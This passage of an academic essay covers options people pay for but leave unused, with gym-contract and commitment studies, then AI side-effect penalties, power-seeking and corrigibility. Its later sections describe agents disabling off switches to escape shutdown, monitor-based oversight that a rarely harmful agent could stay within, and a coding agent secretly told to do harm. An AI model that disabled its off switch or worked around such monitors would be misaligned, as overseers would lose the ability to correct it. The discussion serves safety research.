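The sums in the door game were tiny, but DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied a choice that cost people hundreds of dollars. They had records of every visit by 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over about three years. At two of the clubs, the standard choices were a monthly contract at $70 to $85, an annual contract at ten times the monthly fee, and a ten-visit pass at $100.

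The 866 gym members who chose a monthly contract and paid more than $70 a month averaged 4.36 visits a month over the first six months, at $17.27 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less for the same number of visits with passes. DellaVigna and Malmendier estimate that they lost an average of $614 over a whole membership, out of $1,423 paid.

Monthly members were also paying for the option to cancel. Someone who pays $85 a month for a year pays $1,020, while the annual contract would have cost her $850, so the right to leave early costs her $170. Many members used it late. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and her cancellation, at a cost of $187, and one in five members waited at least four months. After 14 months, people who had started on monthly contracts were 17 per cent more likely to be enrolled than people who had started on annual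 ones, although the annual members had gone to the gym more often in the early months. An annual contract ended by itself, whereas a monthly one continued until the member did something about it. (By the 27th month the difference was no longer significant.)

DellaVigna and Malmendier think the members were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, and so expected to exercise more often and cancel sooner than they did. Their evidence about expectations comes from different people, 48 of whom they interviewed in a Californian shopping mall. The gym users among them expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while the average in the New England records was 4.17. Someone who went 9.5 times would be right to pay $70, since each visit would cost her about $7.40.

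A sophisticated planner might choose the monthly contract for a different reason, as a mild form of precommitment. If she knows that she will be tempted to stay at home, she may want each visit to be free so that she goes more often. This could explain why members overpaid, but not why they took so long to cancel. If the trouble of cancelling is usually worth about $10 or less, a sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 who has stopped going would cancel within about five days on average. A naive person can take far longer because she always expects to cancel soon. With a β of 0.7, DellaVigna and Malmendier's model of naive members produces the observed delay of more than 60 days.

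Other explanations account for part of the evidence. Members may have forgotten to cancel, but people who knew they were forgetful would have avoided a contract that renews itself. Staff may have pressed members to sign up, but that would explain less well why monthly members stayed longer than annual ones. Ignorance of the alternatives cannot fully explain the choice of contract, because one group's health insurer told them they could pay $6 a visit, and those who chose monthly contracts still paid $10.31. The members who paid most per visit also tended to be slow to cancel, though the correlation was only about 0.19. We would expect such a correlation if a single failing caused both problems.

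Another question in the mall interviews comes closer to the case of a person who predicts she will not use an option. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked people to suppose that they would go to the gym five times a month if they took a monthly contract. Thirty of the 48 then preferred passes at $10 a visit, but 18 preferred to pay $70 a month, or $14 a visit. If these 18 answered as they were asked to, they were not overestimating how often they would go. Perhaps they disliked paying by the visit, or wanted to be able to go more often even though they did not expect to. The question was hypothetical, however, and the sample was small.

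### Payments to remember

Using a gym membership takes effort every time, but people also fail to use options that take almost no effort, because they forget. Ericson (2011), in *Forgetting We Forget*, inferred from people's choices how likely they thought they were to remember to claim a delayed payment. For example, someone who would give up an automatic $15 for $20 that she has to claim later acts as if she were at least 75 per cent sure of claiming it. Participants' choices implied at least that probability, but they claimed the money only about half the time. At that rate, a claim to $20 is worth about $10 on average, so giving up $15 for it loses about $5.

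Forgetting is hard to separate from procrastination here, because a person might remember the payment and keep putting off the claim. Haushofer's *The Shape of Forgetting* reports experiments in which participants only had to send a text message at a set time. After five weeks, they forgot a reward worth 1.4 times their daily income 52 per cent of the time, and the chance of forgetting followed a power function of the delay. Procrastination is a less likely explanation for these results, because sending a text takes so little effort.

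Removing the option would not help people who forget to use it. A reliable reminder would raise the value of Ericson's $20 claim from $10 to $20, because a person who has forgotten the claim still wants the money. A large gap between what people could do and what they do is therefore not enough to show a self-control problem, since they may have forgotten.

### Forecasts of unpleasant work

We cannot use gym records to separate a person's bias from her ignorance of it unless we also know what she expected. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants over seven weeks to choose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date. The same participants also predicted how many they would choose to do when the time came.

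Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which corresponds to a β of about 0.83. They predicted little of this drop. One set of estimates by Augenblick and Rabin implies that participants anticipated only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias, as if they expected their later β to be about 0.97 to 0.985. For example, a person who would choose 40 tasks for a day next week might predict choosing more than 39 when the day came, but then choose only 35 or 36.

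In the 52-week task, an error of four or five tasks would be enough to make someone wait until the last week, just as complete naivety would.

Participants also wanted to do 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they had just been working, even if the tasks were for another day. Augenblick and Rabin call this projection bias, because people project their present tiredness onto a day when they will be rested. This bias can make people undervalue an option as well as overvalue it. For example, someone who decides whether to renew her gym membership right after a hard session may underestimate how willing she will be to exercise next week.

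More recent work suggests that such experiments may understate present bias. They often ask participants for many decisions and then carry out one at random, so participants can't be sure that any given choice will count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days before the work and again just before it started. Present bias was greater when the workers knew for certain that their decision would take effect. Someone who can definitely stay at home this evening may therefore find it harder to go to the gym than a typical experiment would suggest. However, this finding does not show whether people foresee their present bias.

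### Asking for fewer options

We would expect some people who foresee their bias to pay for precommitment, and economists have often taken demand for it as a sign of sophistication. Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022) tested this inference with 1,248 gym members in *Who Chooses Commitment?*. Members chose between receiving a sum of money outright and receiving the same sum only if they visited the gym often enough over the following weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so the obvious reason to accept it was to make oneself go.

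Many members accepted, and the contracts increased their attendance. But the researchers also offered contracts that paid members only if they rarely went to the gym. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Someone might have a reason to commit to one or the other, but it is hard to see how she could have a reason to commit to both. Some members probably misunderstood the offers, chose carelessly or thought the researchers wanted them to accept.

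Whether people took a contract also had little connection with separate measures of how biased they were or thought they were. Demand for the contracts fell when Carrera and colleagues gave members information that made them more aware of their self-control problems.

A partially naive person may also want commitment because she overestimates how well it will work, which could help explain this result. Suppose that she will not exercise without a contract, that the contract costs her $80 if she misses the target, and that the extra exercise is worth $30 to her. If she thinks she has a 0.9 chance of meeting the target, the contract seems worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 80 = 19 dollars. If her true chance is 0.5, it is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 80 = −25 dollars, and she should refuse it once she learns this. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts left members worse off overall, and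 that paying people for each visit would have been a better way to get the same increase in exercise.

This weakens Gul and Pesendorfer's inference from a preference for a smaller menu. Before we apply it to real people, we need some evidence that they are not accepting almost any restriction they are offered.

### Which choices could refute each model

People might also reveal what they expect of themselves without asking for a restriction. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, work out what an observer can learn from people's choices without being told their plans. The observer can't see an abandoned plan in what someone does, so he has to compare her choices on several occasions.

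Suppose two women each choose between two restaurants, North and South, on Monday and again on Tuesday. Both restaurants always serve soup and pasta, and each also serves lobster on a different one of the two days. Both women order soup every time.

| Day | Where the lobster is | Anna goes to | Beth goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | North | South | North |
| Tuesday | South | North | South |

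Anna always avoids the lobster, and this refutes the naive model. A naive planner goes wherever she can get the meal she currently ranks highest. If Anna is naive, Monday's choice means she prefers either soup or pasta at South to everything at North, and Tuesday's choice means she prefers either soup or pasta at North to everything at South. These cannot both be true, because soup and pasta are available at both restaurants on both days. A sophisticated planner could make Anna's choices, because she might expect to order the lobster if she saw it on the menu, and prefer not to order it.

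Beth always goes to the restaurant that has lobster and never orders it, which refutes the sophisticated model. She ordered soup at North on Monday, when lobster was on the menu, so she would also have ordered soup there on Tuesday, when it was not. Likewise, she ordered soup at South on Tuesday, so she would have ordered soup there on Monday. If she had predicted this correctly, she would have known she was choosing between soup at North and soup at South on both days, yet she chose North on Monday and South on Tuesday. The naive model can explain her choices. Each day she goes out intending to have the lobster, then changes her mind at the table.

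In general, choices refute the naive model if, over some set of occasions, every outcome that a person's first steps left open was also available through a first step she rejected on one of those occasions. Choices refute the sophisticated model if they imply a circle of preferences among outcomes she could have predicted. An observer can infer what she would have predicted from a first step if she once took that step, faced a menu that included everything on the present one, and chose something that is still available. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if her first steps are all different, each model can explain any choices that pass its test. If she repeats a first step, her later choices can also refute both models. For example, neither model fits her if she orders soup at North one day and pasta there another day, with both dishes available each time.

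Both models assume that a diner cares only about where she eats and what she orders, and that her tastes are the same on both days. But Anna might be able to resist the lobster and find the effort unpleasant. Beth might enjoy having a longer menu for its own sake, or be unsure what she will want. She might also have no preference between soup at North and soup at South, and choose at random. An observer could test for indifference by charging a small entry fee at the restaurant with the lobster. If Beth still went there on both days, indifference would not explain her choices.

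A single observation cannot refute either model in this general setting. Researchers who study household spending often have only one record for each household, so they have to make stronger assumptions about the household's preferences. Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021) tested whether such records could satisfy equations that hold for a sophisticated consumer with β-δ preferences. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that some records satisfy the equations even though no such consumer could produce them, and that for certain patterns of prices, any spending satisfies them. So a household that passes the test is not necessarily sophisticated.

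### Naive, resolute or sophisticated

Hey and Lotito (2009), in *Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, made the classification easier by observing both what people chose and how much they valued the chance to choose. The inconsistency in their experiment came from people's attitudes to risk, not from impatience.

Risk can make plans inconsistent. Many people prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Suppose a woman with these preferences has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a fork where she must choose between the certain $3,000 and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Before she knows whether she will reach it, she plans to gamble, because she prefers the resulting 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. If she reaches the fork, however, she prefers the certain $3,000.

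| Planner | Beforehand, values the problem as | At the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | A 20% chance of $4,000 | Takes the $3,000 |
| Resolute | A 20% chance of $4,000 | Gambles |
| Sophisticated | A 25% chance of $3,000 | Takes the $3,000 |

Researchers can identify resolute planners by their choice at the fork and distinguish naive from sophisticated planners by their earlier valuations. Hey and Lotito found that most of their participants were either naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated.

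If this is right, most people value a menu by the best use they could make of it, and a large minority of them then use it that way, so for that minority the valuation is also an accurate forecast. These proportions may not hold outside the laboratory. Experiments are short, while a gym member has to keep to her plan for months, including on evenings when she is tired. Hey and Lotito also observed people sticking to plans about gambles, and someone who can do that may still be unable to get up at six to run.

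### Whether the buyer was wrong

These studies suggest that people often value an option more than the use they will make of it, in large part because they mispredict that use. The door game suggests that a dislike of losing options also contributes. Possibilists and actualists disagree about the case of people who correctly predict that they won't use an option and pay for it anyway, but there is much less evidence about such people.

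Suppose a gym visit is worth $15 to a woman, before subtracting what she pays for it. She could go 12 times a month, but she knows she will go four times whichever way she pays.

| How she pays | If she goes 12 times | If she goes 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| $80 a month | 100 | −20 |
| $10 a visit | 60 | 20 |

Possibilists should tell her to take the monthly contract and go 12 times. Actualists should tell her to pay by the visit, which leaves her $40 better off if she goes four times. The attendance records make the prediction of four visits more credible, but both sides already accept it. How many gym members in New England value contracts by their best use does not settle whether she should compare her options at 12 visits or at four.

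Evidence about how people behave can still change a securitist's advice to her, because that advice depends on whether any plan she could make now would get her to the gym more often. Hey and Lotito's resolute participants suggest that some people can rely on their plans, at least for a short time. She would learn more about whether she is one of them from her own record of keeping plans than from an average across participants.

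## Criteria that score preserved options by the best future policy

The gym member knows what a visit is worth to her, and the only doubt is whether she will go. AI researchers worry about a different problem, a machine that reliably pursues the wrong goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that may break expensive equipment if its designers describe its job badly. The designers can correct the description as soon as they notice the mistake, but the equipment will still be broken. They would therefore like the robot to leave the equipment usable, even if its present job gives the robot no reason to use it.

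Designers could forbid particular kinds of damage, but only those they foresee. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) considers more general rules. A ban on irreversible acts would stop a robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A fixed penalty for such acts would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how much an act reduces what the machine could do afterwards.

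### Rewards, policies and values

The agent in this work is a program that chooses one act at each step. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can reach, and a policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The value of a policy is the total reward it brings, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.81 now. Because the discount rate is constant, the agent has none of the present bias that makes people abandon their plans. If it leaves an option unused, it does so because using that option would bring less reward.

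The optimal value of a situation is the value of the best policy the agent could follow from there. This is the best-use value of the agent's menu under one reward function. Researchers write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the value of doing *a* in situation *s* and following the best policy afterward.

### Attainable utility preservation

In the method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli call attainable utility preservation, the agent pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ be the values for the *i*-th of these, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

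Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

and in place of its task reward *R*(*s*, *a*) the agent receives

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

A higher λ makes the agent more cautious. Scale(*s*) can be the sum of the values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

Suppose an agent is two moves away from a room that it doesn't need for its task. One auxiliary reward function pays 1 on entering the room, and γ is 0.9, so the optimal value for that goal is 0.81. If the agent locks the door for good, this value falls to 0. If it does nothing, the value stays at 0.81. The penalty for locking the door is therefore 0.81, even if the agent would never have gone in. (If we scored the room by the agent's predicted conduct, locking it would cost nothing.)

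This calculation compares the situations that the two acts lead to, as Krakovna and colleagues' version of the measure does. In the formula above, doing nothing also takes up a step, so the penalty before scaling is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. If there is only one auxiliary goal, Scale(*s*) is also 0.729, and the final penalty for locking the door is exactly λ. If there were ten auxiliary goals of equal value and only one required the room, the final penalty would be a tenth of λ.

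The agent is also penalized for becoming more capable. If the door were about to lock by itself, wedging it open would incur the same penalty as locking it does in the original example. Turner and colleagues chose this rule because an agent that people are about to switch off could pursue almost any goal better if it escaped, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage escape.

### Reachability, power and empowerment

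Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces auxiliary goals with states of the environment. A state's reachability is γ to the power *n* if the agent needs at least *n* steps to reach it, and 0 if the agent can never reach it. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with if the agent had done nothing. Locking the door lowers the room's reachability from 0.81 to 0. Every state behind the door adds its own loss, so locking a cupboard incurs a smaller penalty than locking a wing of the building.

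Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar measure from the idea that designers may later give the agent another task in the same place. The agent earns extra reward for being able to do possible future tasks well. This reward alone could lead it to take food from someone who is eating, because a future task might involve the food. So they give credit for a future task only to the extent that the agent could also have done it if it had done nothing beforehand.

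*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power as its average optimal value over a range of reward functions, after leaving out its present reward and rescaling. Suppose the reward for staying in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state gets ½ per step on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets ⅔, and one that can settle in the best of three gets ¾.

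Empowerment measures, without using rewards, how much information an agent's actions could carry about the resulting state. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. An agent that can reach four places has an empowerment of 2 bits, which falls to about 1.6 bits if one place is locked. Krakovna and colleagues object that empowerment does not distinguish between the places, so an agent could lock one door and open another without changing its score.

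| Criterion | Future conduct it uses | Effect of locking the door |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | The best policy for each auxiliary goal | Value for the room goal falls from 0.81 to 0 |
| Relative reachability | The quickest route to each state | Reachability of the room falls from 0.81 to 0 |
| Power | The best policy for each possible goal | Average optimal value falls by 0.081 if one goal in ten is to enter the room |
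| Empowerment | The acts that would give the most control over the result | The number of reachable places falls by one |

None of these criteria uses a prediction of what the agent will do. The definition of power has the same form as Kreps's formula for the value of flexibility, with reward functions in place of tastes. The diner would choose by whichever taste she turned out to have. So to use the same formula here, we need some reason to think the agent will have the goal we use to value the room.

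### Keeping the room for a corrected agent

The reason is that designers may change the agent's goal. *Conservative Agency* describes designers who give the agent a reward function, watch what it does, correct the function and repeat. The agent ignores the room under its old goal but might need it under a new one. A possibilist would also value the room at its best use, but would do so because the present agent could go in. The defence from later correction instead relies on the prediction that a corrected agent would go in if its new goal required it.

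Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, formulate this defence mathematically. The agent knows how likely each reward function is to be the true one, and at a random later time the designer tells it which one is. It then does best by following an optimal policy for that function. Until then, it does best by maximising the average reward it can expect before being told, plus the discounted average optimal value of the situation it will be in when it is told. They compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits where he could quickly pick up a range of likely customers.

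In this problem the best-use value and the predicted-use value are equal, because the agent is certain to act optimally once it knows the true goal. We can use this to work out what the room is worth. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the true goal is to enter the room, and that the agent will stay two moves away from it until the correction comes. If the chance of a correction is *p* at every step, leaving the door unlocked is worth

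0.1 × 0.81 × 0.9*p* / (1 − 0.9(1 − *p*)).

| Chance of correction at each step, *p* | Value of leaving the door unlocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0 |

The defence gives the designers a reason to make the agent keep the door unlocked, but it doesn't justify a penalty of 0.81. They would have to set λ low enough to allow for the chance that no correction comes soon, or that the new goal has nothing to do with the room.

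### Where the defence gives out

The model assumes that the designer reveals the whole truth at once and the agent then acts on it perfectly. If the second goal is also wrong, the agent may keep ignoring the room. The OECD's forest example depended on a similar assumption about the government.

The model also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the correction comes. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent that maximises its own power may stop people from correcting it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* makes this worry more precise. It proves that in many environments where people could switch an agent off, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. An agent that disables its off switch keeps its own options but removes one of its designers' options.

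Attainable utility preservation discourages this by penalising gains as well as losses, but the defence that appeals to later correction does not support penalising gains in general. If the door is about to lock by itself, wedging it open now would leave a later, corrected agent better off. Krakovna and colleagues make the related point that penalising every change can keep an agent from making desirable ones.

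Penalising gains can also fail to protect the off switch, because the measure values each action as if the agent will follow the best policy afterwards. Suppose people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. For that goal, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now is worth 249, because the best policy would disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the real choice is between staying on and shutting down. Turner and colleagues solve this by supposing that the agent does nothing for several more steps before they compare the optimal values. By then the agent that did nothing is off, so the difference is large. This replaces the best policy with a fixed assumption about what the agent will do in the near future.

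The comparison with doing nothing also causes problems. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. *Conservative Agency* compares each act with doing nothing at that moment. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Comparing with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start would solve this, but then an agent whose job is to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt, so that things end up as they would have without it.

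People may also want the room for themselves. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested to Turner that breaking a vase is bad because the owner can no longer use it, whatever the robot can do. Turner answered that a robot's abilities are easier to specify than a person's, and that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. This does not help if the robot can do things people can't. For example, if it locked the door with a code only it knew, the room would remain almost as valuable by the robot's measure, but the people outside would have to ask it to fetch things.

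The designers also don't know which goals to include. Turner and colleagues chose random goals on the theory that being able to do one thing often goes with being able to do another. Turner said on the podcast that he had no formal explanation for this in 2019.

### Early results in small worlds

Researchers first tested these ideas in gridworlds, simple computer environments made of squares. In one, an agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest path leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can move it again. In the 2018 experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with no penalty took the short path, as did one whose penalty depended only on whether it could restore the earlier state. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer path.

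*Conservative Agency* compared several methods in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting back a vase it had rescued and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five tests. Relative reachability failed with the off switch and the vase, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass with their baseline and a penalty for gains. A version of their own method that penalised only losses also disabled the off switch. In these worlds, as few as five random auxiliary goals prevented side effects. But no auxiliary goal had any value after the episode ended, so finishing the task incurred the full penalty of λ. Since the reward for finishing was 1, the agent never finished if λ was above 1.

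The 2022 paper tested the defence from later correction more directly. An agent acted for ten steps, and the researchers then scored how well it could pursue a goal it had not known about. They did this for 1,000 random goals in two of the gridworlds. The cautious agent beat an ordinary one on 78 per cent of the goals in the world with the crate, but on only 49 per cent in the world with the person, where the median difference was close to zero. It did far better in both worlds when the hidden goal was to finish the task without the side effect, which is what its designers had built it to do. The researchers could not explain why the random goals gave such different results in the two worlds, so these tests only partly support the theory that keeping some options open protects the rest.

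The method later worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes this work but says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. On the podcast, he also doubted that limiting an advanced AI's impact would control it. Even if designers knew how to set such a limit, he expected competing firms to keep loosening it.

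### Scores in place of optimal values

Recent work keeps the comparison with doing nothing but relies less on optimal values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding impact and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. This deals with one weakness of the defence from later correction, because the agent no longer has to value its own options to leave people free to correct it.

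In the one-step version, the impact penalty is the average change in a set of scores, such as one for whether the off switch works, calculated from the agent's beliefs before and after the act. If one of ten scores were 1 for an unlocked door and 0 for a locked one, locking the door would add 0.1 to the penalty, however far away the room was. The calculation involves no future policy, best or predicted. But the designers would have to think of including a score that depends on the door, and random goals were supposed to spare them from listing what mattered.

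Nayebi proves that in this one-step setting, the best policy for these objectives is to wait for approval whenever possible. Waiting gives a person the option to switch the agent off, which is valuable only if the person uses it well. To prove that people benefit overall, he assumes that the person always switches the agent off when letting it act would be worse on average, given what the person knows. He also assumes that switching it off immediately would do no harm on average.

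*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three weaknesses of attainable utility preservation. Designers have to compute optimal values for every auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The paper keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the optimal values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models that review each proposed act. If the overseers score an act very differently from a designated safe act, the agent needs a large gain to justify taking the proposed one.

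They also adjust λ after each act. It changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss from that act, between 0 and 1, α is the acceptable rate of violations, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05, a full violation raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless act lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 harmless acts to cancel one full violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss is at most α if the safe act never does harm and the overseers' scores always distinguish it from the alternatives. They tested the method on text-based games and on software repairs, where a coding agent sometimes had secret instructions to do harm. Violation rates came close to the targets in both, but the coding agent completed fewer repairs than it did without oversight.

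This method's protection of the room depends on what the overseers score. If they consider what a future user could do there, they will score locking the door very differently from leaving it alone. If they consider only what the present agent is likely to do, they may score the two acts almost the same, and λ would have to be very high to prevent the agent from locking the door.

Adjusting λ afterwards may not help, because the agent must learn of a loss before it can become more cautious. Locking the door does no visible harm until someone wants to use the room, and in the meantime every apparently harmless act lowers λ. Overman and Bayati show that their guarantee holds under limited delays, but the correction that makes the room useful may come much later. They also say that controlling an average rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent that locks only one door in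 its lifetime can stay within its target rate even if that door is the one its designers will need.

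## Criteria that use a predicted future policy

We can ask what an agent will do in a room instead of what it could do there. Turner touches on this question in *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of essays published under the name TurnTrout. He suggests that an event matters to a person when it changes her attainable utility, meaning how well she expects to achieve her goals. In a note to one of the essays, "The Gears of Impact", he distinguishes two readings of the term. Attainable utility is close to an optimal value if it means what she could achieve, but closer to a prediction based on the policy she will follow if it means what she will achieve.

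Turner uses the second reading to describe how people react to events. Someone who loses a ticket she never meant to use doesn't expect to achieve any less, so the loss hardly affects her. His account assumes that people have reasonable beliefs about their own future behaviour, but he doesn't explain how people form these beliefs. He says nobody knows how to formalise that kind of reasoning.

### A forecast that makes itself true

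In the locked-door example, going into the room is worth 0.81 to an agent two moves away. Let *q* be the predicted chance that the agent will go straight in if the door stays unlocked. On the predicted-use reading, locking the door loses 0.81*q* rather than the full 0.81.

If there is one chance in ten that the designers will soon give the agent a goal that requires the room, *q* is 0.1 and the loss is 0.081. This is an advantage over the best-use score, because the designers don't have to lower λ separately to allow for the chance that nobody will need the room.

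But the forecast might cover only what the agent will do under its present goal. Then *q* is 0, and the agent can lock the door without penalty. Once it has locked the door, it never goes in, so the forecast comes true.

Suppose locking the door gains the agent 0.05 on its task, and the agent subtracts the full loss of 0.81*q*. It will lock the door if *q* is below about 0.06. If the true chance is 0.1 but the forecast is 0, it locks the door when it should have left it open. Nothing that happens afterwards will reveal the mistake, just as a pessimistic Procrastinate never learns that she would have written the reviews she declined. The agent was right that it would not go in, but wrong that it would not go in if the door were open, and only the second claim bears on what the open door is worth. To test that claim, the designers would have to leave some doors open and see whether the agent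 goes in.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the designers have a forecast that is nearly right in every situation. We can measure its error by the total variation distance between the forecast and the true policy, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of acts. If the forecast probability of a left turn is 1 and the true probability is 0.95, the distance is 0.05. Let *e* be the largest such distance in any situation. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

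Write *V* for the value of the true policy and *V̂* for the value of the forecast policy. Let *Q̂*(*s*, *a*) be the value of doing *a* in situation *s* and following the forecast policy afterwards. The difference *Â*(*s*, *a*) = *Q̂*(*s*, *a*) − *V̂*(*s*) is how much the agent gains by departing from the forecast policy for a single step. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, says that

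*V*(*s*₀) − *V̂*(*s*₀) = Σₜ γᵗ E[*Â*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

where the averages are over the situations and acts that the true policy leads to.

To see why, we can start with an agent that follows the true policy for one step and the forecast policy from then on. Its value differs from *V̂* by the average of *Â* at the first step. If it follows the true policy for a second step as well, its value changes by γ times the average of *Â* at that step. If we keep adding steps, we end up with an agent that always follows the true policy, and the changes add up to the full difference between its value and *V̂*.

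We can now limit each term. In any situation, the average of *Â* under the true policy is the difference between two averages of *Q̂*, one under each policy. The two policies disagree about at most a share *e* of the probability, and no two values of *Q̂* differ by more than 1/(1 − γ). So each average is at most *e*/(1 − γ) in size. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives

|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ *e*/(1 − γ)².

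With *e* at 0.05 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 5 out of a possible 10.

The true error can't get quite that high. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until it makes a wrong move, after which it earns nothing. It is predicted never to make one, but it has a 0.05 chance of doing so at each step. The forecast value is 10 and the true value is 0.95/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.55, so the error is 3.45. This is the worst possible case, because the two policies earn the same until they first disagree, and from then on the agent can lose at most all the remaining reward. The lemma gives a higher figure because it also counts a full loss for each later disagreement, even though the agent may have no reward left to lose by then.

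| γ | Highest possible value | Limit from the lemma, *e* = 0.05 | Worst possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 3.45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 500 | 84 |

When the agent looks far ahead, a forecast that is 95 per cent right at every step may therefore give almost no information about the value of an option. It is much more informative about an option that the agent would use up quickly. If the agent is predicted to go straight into the room, and actually makes each of the two moves with a probability of at least 0.95, the room is worth at least 0.73, compared with the predicted 0.81.

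Best-use values can be wrong in the same way if we treat them as predictions, because they assume the agent will always act optimally. An agent that makes a mistake one time in twenty can fall short of its best-use value by as much as the table shows.

### Learning to expect one's own slips

Some learning programs allow for such slips and others don't. Two well-known methods, Q-learning and SARSA, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each act in each situation. After an act earns a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s′*, they move the estimate towards a target:

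Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

SARSA: *r* + γ *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

In Q-learning, the target uses the maximum over all the acts available in *s′*, as if the agent will take the best one next. In SARSA, the target uses *a′*, the act that the agent actually takes next. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* distinguish the target policy, whose value a program learns, from the behaviour policy, which selects the program's acts. SARSA uses one policy for both purposes, whereas Q-learning learns the value of the best policy while the agent follows another.

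Cliff walking, a textbook exercise, shows the difference. The agent has to cross a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. A cliff takes up the ten squares between them. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each move and −100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. To explore, the agent moves in a random direction one time in ten.

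The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top of the grid takes 17. On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, the agent has a 1 in 40 chance of stepping off, so it falls at least once on about 22 per cent of its trips along the edge. These falls reduce its reward by more than 22 per trip on average, while the shorter route saves only 4 moves.

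Q-learning nevertheless learns the route along the edge, because it values each square as if the agent will make no more random moves. SARSA learns to stay away from the cliff and loses less while exploring. If the random moves gradually stop, both methods learn the route along the edge, which is then the best one.

Q-learning resembles a naive planner here and SARSA a sophisticated one, although the agent slips by design, not because its preferences change. But SARSA would be a poor way to value the room. If the agent could reach the room only by two random moves, each with a 1-in-40 chance, its value under SARSA would be about 0.0005. Designers could learn very little from that figure about what the room would be worth to an agent with a reason to enter it.

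Learning best-use values from such an agent is harder than learning the value of its own behavior. The slides describe a "deadly triad": learning about one policy while following another, approximating values instead of keeping a full table, and updating estimates from other estimates. Any two of these are safe together, but with all three the estimates may grow without limit. A designer who tries to learn values for many auxiliary goals from one agent in a large environment can easily need all three.

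### Agents that can change themselves

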